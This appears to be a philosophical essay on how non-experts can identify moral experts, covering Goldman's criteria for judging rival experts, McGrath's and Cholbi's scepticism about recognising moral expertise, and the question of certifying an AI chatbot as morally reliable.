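# Identifying moral experts without being one, and certifying an AI as morally competent

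## What the problem is and the terms it uses

The problem of identifying moral experts arises when someone needs guidance on a moral question and has to decide whose guidance to trust. Some philosophers suspect that she cannot solve it, because she would need good moral judgment to recognize it in someone else, and if she had it she would not need an adviser.

Suppose a family must decide whether to continue tube feeding a relative, Helen. A stroke ten months ago left her permanently unconscious, and she receives food and water through a tube into her stomach. She may live for years with the tube but will die within a few weeks without it. Her neurologists agree on all of this, and the family accepts it. Helen left no instructions, and nobody remembers her talking about such things. The family turns to two advisers. Adler tells them that tube feeding is a medical treatment like any other,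 that it no longer does Helen any good, and that they ought to stop it. Brandt tells them that every living person is owed food and water, that removing the tube would amount to killing her, and that they must not do it. Both advisers are calm, sincere and well informed, and the family finds each persuasive while listening to them. How could the family tell which adviser has better judgment?

### The doctor and the pretender

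The question is far older than hospital ethics. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates and Critias try to define temperance, and Critias proposes that it is a "science of science", a knowledge of what is knowledge and what is not. Socrates grants for the sake of argument that such a science could exist and asks what someone who had it could do with it. He argues that we know health through medicine and building through the art of building, so someone who knew only about knowledge could tell that a man knows something but not what he knows. That person could not distinguish a real doctor from someone pretending to be one (170d-e, in Tsouna's 2022 translation, *Charmides, or On Temperance*).

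Socrates then argues that anyone who wants to test a doctor as a doctor has to find out whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether what he does about them is correct. Nobody can judge either without the art of medicine. So only a doctor can examine a doctor, and Critias agrees that the same holds for every other kind of expert.

Socrates' conclusion looks too strong as a claim about medicine, since people with no medical training do choose doctors, and presumably do better than chance. He is thinking of a test in which the examiner goes through the doctor's statements and treatments and marks them right or wrong. His conclusion is hard to avoid for that test, but other tests may not require judging the medicine itself. In *Experts* (2001), the epistemologist Alvin Goldman, who credits the *Charmides* with stating the problem clearly, compares the layperson to a juror.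 A juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other about a crime he did not see can still find out whether each was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might similarly help a layperson choose between rival experts. The sceptic claims that none of them works in ethics.

Plato came close to raising the moral version of this problem. Near the end of the *Charmides*, Socrates and Critias conclude that medicine and the other arts bring us no real benefit without knowledge of good and evil. Socrates does not go back to ask how anyone would recognize a person who had that knowledge.

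### Novices, experts and reputations

Goldman calls a person in the juror's position a *novice*, meaning someone who has no opinions on a subject, or too little confidence in them to use them to judge rival experts. A scientist evaluating a colleague is not a novice in this sense, because she can compare the colleague's views with her own. Hardly any adult lacks opinions about ethics, so Helen's family are novices because they lack confidence. They have views about killing and about what the sick are owed, and one or two of them may even have a view about feeding tubes, but they do not trust these views enough to overrule Adler or Brandt. A moral novice therefore starts with more opinions on the subject than a novice in physics does, and much will depend on how far she may rely on them.

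An *expert*, in what Goldman calls the objective sense, has many true beliefs about a subject, more than the vast majority of people have, and the skill to use them to find true answers to new questions. Knowing more than others is not enough, because if nearly everyone has many false beliefs about the subject, someone who avoids a few of them is still not an expert. Goldman therefore adds a minimum that does not depend on how much other people know, though he admits that nobody can say exactly where it lies.

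A *reputational expert* is someone whom many people believe to be an expert in the objective sense, whether or not she is one. Grundmann points out in *Experts* that some scientific geniuses go unrecognized and some charlatans are highly regarded. A *putative expert* is someone who claims to be an expert or whom others call one. Until Helen's family knows more, Adler and Brandt are only putative experts.

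Grundmann doubts that giving reliably true answers is enough to make someone an expert. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend, who immediately answers any mathematical question for him. Max's answers are almost always true, but he can't do the mathematics himself, so Grundmann concludes that he isn't an expert. Grundmann is probably right about what the word "expert" means, but for someone who only wants the answer, Max is as good a person to ask as his friend. Helen's family is in much the same position. Before anything else, they need to know how likely an adviser is to be right.

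Knowing the answers in a field is also different from knowing its literature. Goldman separates a field's primary questions, which its researchers want to settle, from secondary questions about what evidence and arguments exist and what leading figures think of them. Two scholars may know the literature equally well but hold opposite views on the primary questions, so one of them may be largely wrong. Goldman would call that scholar an expert only in a weak sense.

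Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, draws a similar line within ethics. His strong moral experts know the correct moral position and can work out what follows from it. His weak moral experts know the positions that people consider serious candidates and can work out what follows from each. Adler and Brandt could both be excellent weak experts. Brandt might show the family that if they would switch off a ventilator that did Helen no good, they need a reason for treating the tube differently. Adler might show them what Brandt's principle implies for a dying patient who refuses food. Either lesson would help the family see what they would be committing themselves to, but neither would settle which starting point is true. Mintz-Woo claims only weak expertise for moral philosophers. One of his reasons is that even if some group reached the right moral beliefs more often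 than others, there would be no generally reliable way to identify it. He takes that point from earlier sceptics and does not argue for it at length, so it restates the problem more than it adds evidence.

### Moral experts

A *moral expert* is someone much more reliable than most people on moral questions, including hard ones. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, asks whether anyone is significantly more reliable than the average person about the moral status of actions and the value of states of affairs, and notes that on common definitions this is more or less the question whether moral experts exist. He also sees the need for a minimum level of reliability. If most people were so biased that they answered moral questions far worse than chance, someone who did only slightly worse than chance would easily surpass them, but it would still be foolish to consult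 her.

An *easy case* is one that nearly all thoughtful people judge alike. An example is whether a nurse may stop Helen's feeding because he stands to inherit from her. A *hard case* is one on which thoughtful people disagree, such as the one Adler and Brandt are arguing about. People want an expert for hard cases, because on easy ones most people already give the answer she would. The distinction rests on agreement, which doesn't guarantee truth. In some societies, most people regarded as thoughtful would have judged slavery acceptable and considered it an easy case.

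Helen's case also raises a *pure moral question*, one that stays open after everybody has agreed on the non-moral facts. The philosopher Sarah McGrath explains the idea in *Sarah McGrath*, a bioethics podcast interview with Pierson and Gibert about moral expertise. A student who learns from a history lecture which Nazi was the worst takes over a moral judgment, but he relies on the lecturer's knowledge of who did what. Someone else might have all the information about factory farming that his adviser has, still be unable to say whether eating meat is wrong, and then believe that it is wrong because she says so. He relies only on her moral judgment. If Adler and Brandt had disagreed about whether Helen could feel hunger, the family could have gone back to the neurologists, but as things stand, no further medical fact will help them.

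*Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, by Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, describes several rival conceptions of the moral expert besides the reliable judge. One, which they trace to Peter Singer, is the skilled reasoner, who understands moral concepts and theories, argues without fallacies, and learns the relevant facts. Her task is to show others how to reach a well-grounded conclusion, and more than one conclusion may be well grounded. Virtue ethicists tend to think of the expert as someone who acts well. Bina and colleagues borrow the example of Julie, who is honest and kind and does the right thing in every situation she meets, but can say little more to explain her actions than that it would be unkind to do otherwise. Hybrid accounts require both good conduct and the ability to explain it. Bina and colleagues favor recognizing more than one kind of moral expert, because a community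 needs both advisers for complicated cases and people whose example it can follow.

That seems a sensible account of what communities need, but Helen's family has a narrower need. They need an adviser who is reliable on the question in front of them, and good reasoning and good character matter to them mainly as possible signs of that reliability. An adviser who reasons flawlessly from a false premise can still lead them to the wrong decision, and Julie may never have come across a case like this one. They also should not dismiss an adviser just because she cannot explain her answers. The mathematician Ramanujan found correct solutions to difficult problems without having proofs of them, and Grundmann still counts him as an expert. Other mathematicians, however, could look for the proofs and confirm that he was right. A large part of the problem is whether anyone can check Julie's advice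 in a similar way.

### Existence, identification, deference

Discussions of moral expertise often conflate three questions: whether moral experts exist, whether non-experts can identify them, and whether anyone should defer to them, that is, adopt a moral view because an expert holds it.

Bina and colleagues report a survey of more than four thousand philosophers from almost a hundred countries. A vast majority said that they believe in moral expertise, though they disagreed about what a moral expert is. Almost 40 per cent credited philosophers with superior analytical skills on moral matters, and almost 50 per cent credited them with both these skills and better knowledge of what is right. The respondents were assessing their own profession, so their answers are weak evidence that these beliefs are right.

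Lohmar argues, without relying on anyone's opinion of philosophers, that one person can be better placed than another to answer a moral question. Before an important moral decision, people gather information, think about similar cases, check themselves for bias and talk to others because they expect to judge better afterwards. If Helen's family would trust their own verdict more after a month of this than on the first evening, they already accept Lohmar's conclusion. The argument assumes that some moral answers are better than others. Someone who denies that will say that neither Adler nor Brandt can be the more reliable, because there is nothing for either of them to be right about.

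Even if moral experts exist, it may be impossible to identify them. McGrath holds roughly that moral expertise is in principle no more suspect than expertise in physics, but that identifying moral experts raises special difficulties. Someone who did identify a moral expert would still have to decide how to use the expert's judgment. Lohmar mentions the possibility of treating an expert's belief as one piece of evidence alongside one's own reasons, which falls short of deference. Other philosophers object to deference in ethics even when the expert is right. They argue that a good decision rests on the reasons that make it right, and that an expert's say-so is not one of those reasons.

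If there is no moral expertise, nobody can identify a moral expert or has reason to defer to one. This is why Sreenivasan, in *A plea for moral deference*, calls the claim that there is no moral expertise the most basic objection to deference. But evidence that experts exist does not help a family that cannot find them, and neither does a proof that deference would be proper. The question from here on is how to identify moral experts.

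The problem now extends to AI chatbots, which people consult on moral questions. If Helen's family described her case to one, they would know no more about its judgment than they know about Adler's, and in some ways less, since they couldn't ask neighbours how it has lived. Goldman defines expertise in terms of beliefs, and it is disputed whether language models have any, but we can ask how often a model's answers are right without settling that. The same system may also advise many families, so a flaw in its judgment would recur across many cases. Its developer, a hospital or a regulator might therefore want to issue a *certificate*, which is a public statement, based on tests, that the system is morally reliable enough for a stated use. What Socrates asked about the person who examines a doctor could then be asked about whoever sets and marks those tests.

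## How laypeople can tell experts apart outside ethics

Suppose a couple want to buy an old house with a long crack in one wall. One surveyor tells them the foundations are sinking and repairs will cost more than they can afford. Another tells them the house moved decades ago and has been stable since. The couple know nothing about foundations and must decide within a week, so they don't have time to become experts themselves. Goldman's 2001 paper is about whether novices in this position can have good reasons to trust one expert more than the other.

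Goldman was partly answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Hardwig allowed that such trust can still lead to knowledge, but Goldman took "blind" to imply that it has no rational justification. Other philosophers hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. That rule doesn't help the couple, because the surveyors contradict each other and nobody can sensibly believe both.

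### Judging experts by one's own opinions

A third surveyor could inspect the wall, form her own opinion and see which of the two agrees with her. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher, writing about how scientists judge their peers, calls this *direct calibration*. She could also judge the two by the opinions of other surveyors whom she has already calibrated directly, which he calls *indirect calibration*. The couple can't use either method because they are novices.

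Goldman offers laypeople five kinds of evidence for judging between rival experts: the arguments the rivals give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts (including the credentials they award), signs of interest or bias, and the rivals' track records. He does not claim the list is complete.

### The rivals' arguments

The couple can check some of what the surveyors tell them. If one says the crack is wider at the top than at the bottom, they can go and look. Goldman calls such statements *exoteric*. A statement is *esoteric* if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot find out from her present position whether it is true. Sometimes she does not understand it, but more often she understands it ("the clay under this wall is still shrinking") and cannot check it.

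An expert's argument can justify a novice in accepting its conclusion, either directly or indirectly. In direct justification, the novice has good reason to accept the premises, sees that they support the conclusion, and accepts it on that basis. This seldom works for the couple, because many of the premises are esoteric and the surveyors also disagree about what the premises show. In indirect justification, the novice infers from how the experts argue which of them knows more. Suppose the first surveyor has a reply whenever the second offers evidence, while the second never manages to answer the first. The couple cannot tell whether the replies are any good, but Goldman thinks they may still take this pattern as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first surveyor has more information or better methods. That would be the best explanation of what they heard. They do not share her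 reasons for her conclusion, but they have some reason to think hers are better than her rival's.

Goldman puts less weight on speed and smoothness, since a coached witness can have both. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanor is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as in adversarial courts.

Even the pattern of replies may mislead. Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, imagines a debate between a scientist and a flat-Earther. There are only a few well-known grounds for thinking the Earth is round, so the flat-Earther can prepare a plausible answer to each. He has no sound arguments for his own view, so he can choose from an unlimited number of unsound ones, some of which will surprise the scientist. Harris concludes that the pretender may well have the advantage, perhaps especially when his view is absurd.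 Harris has a similar worry about David Matheson's proposed test of whether an expert can fit scattered evidence into a coherent whole. Conspiracy theorists do this all the time, as when they build a story about a faked moon landing around a flag that seems to flutter. Indirect justification is probably more useful to the couple, whose surveyors have not trained to win over an audience, than to someone watching a public debate.

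### Agreement among experts

The couple might ask more surveyors and side with the majority. Goldman replies that the number of people who agree means little until we know how they came to agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word. Similarly, hearing a rumor from four people doesn't make it more credible if they all heard it from the same source.

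He proves the point with Bayes' rule, which tells us how far to revise a belief when new evidence comes in. Let H be the hypothesis that the foundations are sinking, and suppose that the couple start by giving it a probability of 0.5. Surveyor X will believe H with probability 0.8 if it is true and with probability 0.4 if it is false, so she is useful but inclined to raise false alarms. Writing X for "surveyor X believes H", the couple should now think:

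P(H | X) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67

The evidence enters this calculation only through the ratio of 0.8 to 0.4. X's belief is twice as likely if H is true as if it is false, so the couple's even odds become two to one. If a second surveyor, Y, also believes H, the ratio for both beliefs together is a product:

[P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]

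If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1, the whole ratio is still 2, and the probability of H stays at 0.67. A hundred more such followers would not change it. The same happens if Y agrees with X only 40 per cent of the time but is just as likely to do so when she is wrong as when she is right, because the two figures of 0.4 cancel. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector* of X.

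Now suppose that Y is as reliable as X and inspects the house himself. Their opinions will still tend to coincide, since both depend on the condition of the same foundations. But if we already knew whether the foundations were sinking, X's opinion wouldn't help us predict Y's, so the two opinions are independent given the truth about H. The second bracket is then 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, the whole ratio is 4, and the probability of H rises to 0.8.

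Y's agreement can also add evidence when he hasn't inspected the house. Suppose he reads X's report, always endorses it when she is right, and catches half of her mistakes. The second bracket is then 1 / 0.5 = 2, as before, so his agreement is as strong evidence as the independent inspector's. Goldman concludes that the value of Y's agreement depends on whether he is more likely to agree with X when she is right than when she is wrong.

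Goldman's formula helps with an objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, which Barnett's *Belief Dependence* examines using the case of a student who cheats in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, and Beth and Chad give another, but the cheat has seen Chad copy from Beth. Most people would say that Chad's answer adds nothing. Lackey points out that Chad may have checked Beth's answer, or at least satisfied himself that she was good at logic, before he copied her, in which case his agreement counts for something. The formula allows for this, because Chad is less likely to agree with Beth when she is wrong if he checks first. Lackey agrees that his answer adds nothing if he copies without thinking, though she attributes this to his irrationality.

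Barnett also shows that opinions can depend on each other even when nobody has copied anybody. He imagines one person who judges the sex of chickens by their head movements and millions who judge it by their strut. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If the lone judge says that a chicken is female and the millions say that it is male, an onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely, because one strut-watcher's verdict is enough to predict all the others. The same reasoning applies to AI models trained on much the same text.

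Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption, and that there is still a qualified case for giving weight to the number of experts on each side. If Y is equally likely to follow X whether X is right or wrong, it follows arithmetically that Y's agreement adds no evidence beyond X's own view. But Goldman does not think that all real experts behave like Y. Scientists have reason to criticize one another, so he allows a novice to presume that they are partly independent.

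Goldman therefore accepts that a novice may often rely on near-unanimity, but not on a modest majority. If every expert is right four times in five, whichever way the truth lies, and a guru and nine followers say H while two independent critics say not-H, the followers add no evidence because they only repeat the guru. The evidence from the guru's camp is then four to one for H, and the evidence from the critics is sixteen to one for not-H. The probability of H is only 0.2, even though ten of the twelve believe it. Goldman's own example is that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

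### Credentials and interests

Credentials are also a kind of agreement. Goldman assumes that examiners award a degree to candidates who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the examiners consider basic. A diploma in surveying therefore shows the couple that established surveyors think its holder competent. Since established astrologers could award diplomas in astrology on the same basis, the couple still needs some reason to trust the people who award a diploma.

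Signs of bias are often easier for a novice to find. If one of the surveyors owns a share in a firm that repairs foundations, the couple can see why that matters without knowing anything about clay. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38 per cent reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

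If company-sponsored analyses almost never come out against a drug, a favorable one gives a reader little information. However, the figures don't show which group was right more often. Companies may have distorted the results, or they may have paid mainly for analyses of drugs they already expected to do well. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is more serious than one person's financial interest, because a novice would find the same bias in everyone she consulted. For instance, a research community that competes for funding might habitually overstate its evidence to outsiders.

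### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence, but judging that success seems to require knowledge the novice lacks. To know how often a surveyor has been right, the novice must know the right answers to the questions she was asked, and anyone who knew those answers could check the surveyor's reliability directly.

His solution is that the same statement can be esoteric from one position and easy to check from another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. This was esoteric to ordinary people in 2000, who could only have guessed whether it was true. When the day comes, anyone in the streets of Santa Fe will be able to tell by looking up. If someone repeatedly makes predictions like this that turn out to be true, onlookers can infer that she has some way of knowing that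 they lack, even if they have no idea what it is.

Laypeople can judge repairs in the same way. Most people don't know how to fix a broken air conditioner or cure a sick animal, but they can see whether recovery comes faster with treatment than without it. Success is unlikely to be luck when there were many possible answers. A doctor who finds the right drug has picked it from tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a workable series of steps among indefinitely many.

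How much a novice can check in this way depends on the field. Harris observes that weather forecasters can prove themselves within days, while historians make few predictions and climate scientists make complex ones that take decades to test. *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts*, a review of research on how experts think, distinguishes "show-it" from "know-it" performances, which differ in how visible, measurable and immediate they are. A good record is evidence of a person's general ability, but she may still have given too little thought to the question at hand. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) similarly distinguishes being an expert from having authority on a particular question, which depends on having a well-founded belief about it. A further difficulty is that moral advice may never produce results that a novice could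 check.

Novices need to verify only a few experts in this way. If those experts train others, Goldman thinks it plausible that the trainees will acquire similar knowledge and methods, though some teachers pass on their skill better than others. Verified experts can also vouch for people they did not train. A diploma then carries weight because it comes from people who have shown they know their subject, and a consensus carries weight because each member has some proven reliability. Goldman does not claim that this will settle every dispute. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up two expert witnesses' records.

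### Formal models of track records

In *Track Records*, Huang tests whether researchers who know exactly how accurate one another's past predictions have been will come to recognize the best among them. In her computer simulation, researchers try to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. At every step, each researcher tosses the coin once and updates her opinion, with more or less random error depending on how well she reasons. Researchers take those with the best records as informants. The choosiest consult only the top 5 per cent, and the least choosy consult the top half. Each researcher then combines her own evidence with the average opinion of her informants, in proportions that vary between researchers.

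In the comparison case, researchers rank one another but base their opinions only on their own tosses. Those with the most accurate opinions soon become the most widely recognized, as Goldman would expect. When researchers also learn from their informants, average accuracy falls and recognition becomes a much weaker sign of accuracy. Some researchers do well early on by luck, others move toward their opinions, and soon everyone has similar opinions. Their records on the coin tosses then barely distinguish the better researchers from the worse. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, researchers who estimate 70 and 72 per cent will have nearly identical records.

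Huang then found that accuracy improved greatly when researchers waited for fifty tosses before consulting anyone, and a little when half of them chose their informants at random. Other models give more encouraging results. In one by Bruner and Holman, researchers gradually learn how many people to consult and which ones, and the reliable researchers end up observing while the unreliable ones listen to them. Huang attributes the difference partly to how slowly Bruner and Holman's researchers settle on whom to trust.

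The researchers in these models are all estimating a simple proportion, so we can't infer from the models how often real sciences go wrong in this way. But the models do show a weakness in how track records turn into reputations. A novice who watches a group of independent forecasters is in a situation similar to Huang's comparison case, where track records work well. If she relies instead on whom the forecasters admire, she may be trusting someone whose reputation came from early luck.

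### Two objections

Matheson also suggested that laypeople look for experts who consider opposing views seriously and admit past mistakes. Harris argues that this would often lead them to the wrong people, because good intellectual practice can look bad from outside. Creationists seem open-minded when they challenge biologists to debates, and the biologists seem dogmatic when they refuse. Similarly, promoters of conspiracy theories who urge people to think for themselves can seem more open-minded than scientists who ask the public to trust the science. Some research suggests that people who believe conspiracy theories are less open-minded than others, though Harris does not regard it as conclusive.

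Harris thinks that trying to solve this problem by having experts display more of these virtues would do harm. A scientist who accepted nothing on a colleague's word would spend her career repeating settled work, and one who gave every discredited idea a fresh hearing would waste her time and might be taken in. If scientists only pretended to have these virtues, by releasing raw data and inviting the public to judge it, they would encourage laypeople to assess evidence themselves, which laypeople do badly. Harris's argument counts heavily against judging experts by their manner, but it has little bearing on judging them by their track record, since an arrogant astronomer can still predict eclipses correctly.

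Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, makes a broader objection. He accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are the right ones and that people already use them, but argues that using them well enough to settle a serious dispute takes expertise. For example, judging whether scientists are suitably independent requires knowing how much they should rely on one another. Most papers have several authors who cannot repeat each other's work, biologists take much of evolutionary theory on trust, and the right amount of reliance varies by field. A novice therefore cannot judge whether climate scientists agree because of the evidence or, as their critics claim, because of groupthink. Impressive credentials and accusations of bias also appear on both sides of such disputes.

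Even a mechanic's record is less informative than it looks. If new brake pads work well, that shows he can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Levy compares novices to experts who judge questions outside their own field, which philosophers call *epistemic trespassing*. He argues that if trained scientists are unreliable when they do this, laypeople can hardly expect to do better.

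Levy thinks the criteria only extend trust we already have. Someone who trusts the established universities will trust the people they honor, while someone who trusts a circle of climate sceptics can apply the same criteria just as conscientiously and reach the opposite belief. Levy would rather change the environment in which people look for advice, for instance by making genuine experts more prominent than charlatans.

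Levy is probably right about long public controversies in which one side works hard to imitate the marks of expertise. But he says that where a record is easy to read, people have usually read it already and the dispute has ended. If so, the criteria give little help in most of the disputes that survive, so those disputes are a poor sample for judging how well the criteria work in general. Levy's account also fits the later steps of Goldman's argument better than the first. When we move from a verified expert to her students, we do extend existing trust, but a person who sees an eclipse on the predicted day needs no prior trust in astronomers to learn that they knew something she did not. The couple with the cracked wall could look for similar evidence by finding houses that each surveyor inspected ten years ago and asking the owners whether the walls have moved.

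## The argument that a novice cannot identify a moral expert

Helen's family could check their advisers' records, as the couple could check their surveyors', by finding other families Adler and Brandt have advised. They might learn that one patient died two weeks after her family followed Adler's advice and stopped the feeding, and that another lived six more years after his family followed Brandt's advice and continued it. But either adviser could have predicted both outcomes. The family wants to know whether those decisions were right, and nothing that happened afterwards seems to settle that.

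Difficulties of this kind have led some philosophers to conclude that a novice can never identify a moral expert. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. A novice may treat someone as a moral expert only if she has evidence that the person is reliable on hard moral questions.
2. No independent check supplies that evidence.
3. So she must use her own moral judgment on those questions.
4. If her judgment is good enough for this, she does not need the expert, and if it is not, it shows nothing about the expert.
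5. So nobody who needs a moral expert can identify one.

The standard in the first premise is no higher than the one a careful person would apply to a surveyor. The premise mentions hard questions because easy ones, such as the one about the nurse who stands to inherit, don't distinguish Adler from Brandt. Giving the wrong answer about the nurse would disqualify an adviser, but nearly everyone gives the right one.

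An *independent check* is a way to find out whether a putative expert was right without using the kind of judgment being tested. Goldman's eclipse is one, since a person can see it without knowing any astronomy. The family seems to have no such check. They could ask the hospital chaplain which adviser is wiser, but then they would need evidence that the chaplain is a good judge of that, and the same goes for anyone who vouched for the chaplain.

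That leaves their own judgment as a way to assess Adler. Suppose they go through ten of Adler's past cases, decide what they think each family should have done, and find that Adler agrees with them in seven. If they have good reason to trust their verdicts on those ten cases, they presumably have as much reason to trust their verdict on Helen, and so don't need an adviser. This is the *redundancy premise*, the claim that anyone who can tell who judges well in ethics does not need a moral expert.

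Now suppose that their verdicts on hard cases are no better than coin tosses. Let p be the probability that Adler is right about a case and q the probability that the family is. Assume that each case has two possible answers and that the family's mistakes are unconnected with Adler's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agreement) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If q is 0.5, this comes to 0.5 whatever p is. An excellent adviser and a hopeless one would agree with the family equally often, so the seven agreements are no evidence of which kind Adler is. In practice the mistakes are often connected, which makes things worse. In their interview with McGrath, Pierson and Gibert point out that someone with poor moral judgment will choose advisers who share her mistakes, because those are the people who agree with her. Someone with a terrible sense of direction, by contrast, can still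 find out who has a good one.

Most people's moral judgment is presumably better than a coin toss and worse than an expert's, and premise 4 is much less obvious for them than for people at either extreme.

### Three versions

In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi called this difficulty the *credentials problem*. He argued that moral experts don't need to seek out other people's moral expertise, while non-experts don't know enough to tell whether a putative expert's advice on a complex moral situation is correct. He considered the problem insurmountable, whether or not moral experts exist. Cholbi divides people into experts and non-experts, whereas the numbered argument divides them by whether they can recognize an expert, which leaves open the possibility that some non-experts can. The redundancy premise must therefore cover those non-experts too, which makes it a stronger claim than Cholbi's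 that experts don't need experts.

Cholbi also considered whether a richer definition of a moral expert would help. On the traditional account, an expert reliably gives correct advice and can justify it. He thought this too thin, because it would count someone who was unmoved by her own advice. If an expert must also act on her moral judgments, the family can look at how Brandt has lived. Perhaps he nursed his own unconscious mother for years. Cholbi argued that non-experts still could not use this definition to assess claims to expertise. That seems right, since Brandt's devotion would show that he is sincere, but sincere people can be mistaken. A lack of such devotion is also hard to interpret. When Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath about ethicists who do not live by their own views, she mentioned doctors who smoke outside the hospital, whose medical knowledge nobody doubts.

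Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that experts cannot properly advise non-experts without knowledge of moral theory. The family could therefore ask whether Adler and Brandt have this knowledge, but each may have mastered a theory, and the family would still need to know which theory is correct.

Scott LaBarge discussed the problem two years before Cholbi, drawing on Socrates' conclusion in the *Charmides* that only a doctor can examine a doctor. If the same is true of ethics, only a moral expert can examine a moral expert.

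McGrath's version is more cautious than Cholbi's. McGrath argued in 2008 that we are not now in a position to identify moral experts, according to Sherman's *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (2014). One reason she gave is that we lack an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" that would show who is getting things right. The other is that philosophers' long study of moral questions has not brought them to agree. In the interview she compares ethics with cobbling. Two cobblers may have different theories of how to make a shoe, but their customers can tell which shoes are comfortable and last. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, also have different theories and give different answers, but McGrath sees no way to tell which of them is more reliable except by using our own moral judgment.

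Still, she calls this a difference in degree. Many people believe that societies fare worse when they act unjustly, so unrest may be some evidence of injustice. If moral theorists had a breakthrough and all came to agree, we might think we could tell who the experts were. McGrath's 2008 claim also applies to the experts themselves, who can't at present know that they are experts. This is a difficulty for the redundancy premise, because a person with excellent judgment who cannot tell that it is excellent may sensibly keep seeking advice.

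Premise 2 also has to exclude indirect checks. *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers* (2020) defines a *cognitive island* as a field in which it takes expertise to evaluate experts. Inexpert people must have no test for expertise in the field, and the field must have no link to another in which they do have one. If good moral judgment reliably went together with some skill that anyone can measure, ethics would not be a cognitive island, even if nobody could test moral advice directly. The paper treats ethics as a plausible candidate for a cognitive island but rejects the conclusion that inexpert people in such a field are entirely unable to find experts. Its more moderate warning is that their inexpertise may lead them to pick bad ones.

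### Why deferring to a moral expert looks odd

In papers from 2009 and 2011, McGrath also used our distrust of moral experts to raise a puzzle about the nature of morality. *Moral realism* is the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone believes or prefers. If it is true, we would expect some people to be better than others at discovering these facts, just as some people know more geography. Deferring to them should then seem as ordinary as asking a geographer where Tartu is, but it seems odd. McGrath's example is a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but believes that it is wrong because his wife says so. It would not seem odd if he had turned left at a junction because his wife has the better sense of direction. Perhaps moral deference seems odd because there are no moral facts for an expert to know.

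The puzzle concerns only what McGrath calls *pure* moral deference, which is deference on a pure moral question by someone who is not tired, drunk or biased. There's nothing odd about people in a quarrel asking a stranger who is in the wrong, since they know that their own stake in it distorts their judgment.

McGrath, a realist, stresses in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) how formidable the puzzle is, and she doesn't claim a definitive solution. She favors the response that in ethics we want to understand why an action is right as well as to know that it is, and deferring doesn't give us that understanding. She also doubts that giving up realism would explain why moral deference seems odd. Nobody defers about whether to cheer for the Yankees, because everyone knows it isn't a matter of fact. But most people argue about abortion as though there were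 a right answer. Even if there were none, that couldn't explain why moral deference seems odd to them, because they don't believe it.

Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, offer a different explanation of why moral deference looks suspect. They use Thomas Kelly's definition of *epistemic peers* on a question as two people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. They argue that once we set aside every case in which the adviser is better informed or thinks more clearly, the remaining adviser is only a peer. Adopting a peer's view wholesale is odd on any subject. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who finds that a peer disagrees with her should keep her view, move toward the peer's or suspend judgment, but none of these options is simply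 adopting the peer's view. Moral deference would then look suspect for a reason that isn't specific to morality, and this would not threaten moral realism.

Davia and Palmira also offer a counterexample to McGrath's explanation. Suppose you must make a moral decision and know that a neurosurgeon will afterwards erase your memory of how you made it. Whether you defer or think for yourself, you will end up without understanding, yet they find deferring just as suspicious as in ordinary cases. It is an odd case to rest much on, as they partly admit.

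Davia and Palmira's own explanation depends on people in pure cases really being peers. One objection is that the adviser could be familiar with moral facts that the other person has missed. They reply that someone using the puzzle against realism cannot raise this objection, because it grants that such facts exist. But she may be assuming realism only to derive something implausible from it, which does not commit her to such facts. Kelly's definition of a peer also covers only general virtues. Two equally intelligent and unbiased surveyors with the same measurements may still differ in how well they read a crack, and people might differ in moral judgment in the same way. If they do, some pure cases involve a real expert.

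Even so, Davia and Palmira may be right about how such cases look. Helen's family has the same neurological reports as Adler. If he has better judgment than they do, they cannot easily tell, so following him would look to them like following an equal. People would be suspicious of moral deference whether there were no moral experts or only ones nobody could recognize, so their suspicion gives little help in deciding between these possibilities.

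### What the argument does not establish

The five steps concern only the evidence a novice can have, so they do not imply that there are no moral experts. Cholbi and McGrath both present the problem as one that would remain even if experts existed, and Davia and Palmira say that their explanation leaves room for them. In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, Archard (2011) rejects the argument that philosophers lack moral expertise because there is no clear way to identify moral experts. He opposes deference to philosophers because of the values of autonomy and democracy.

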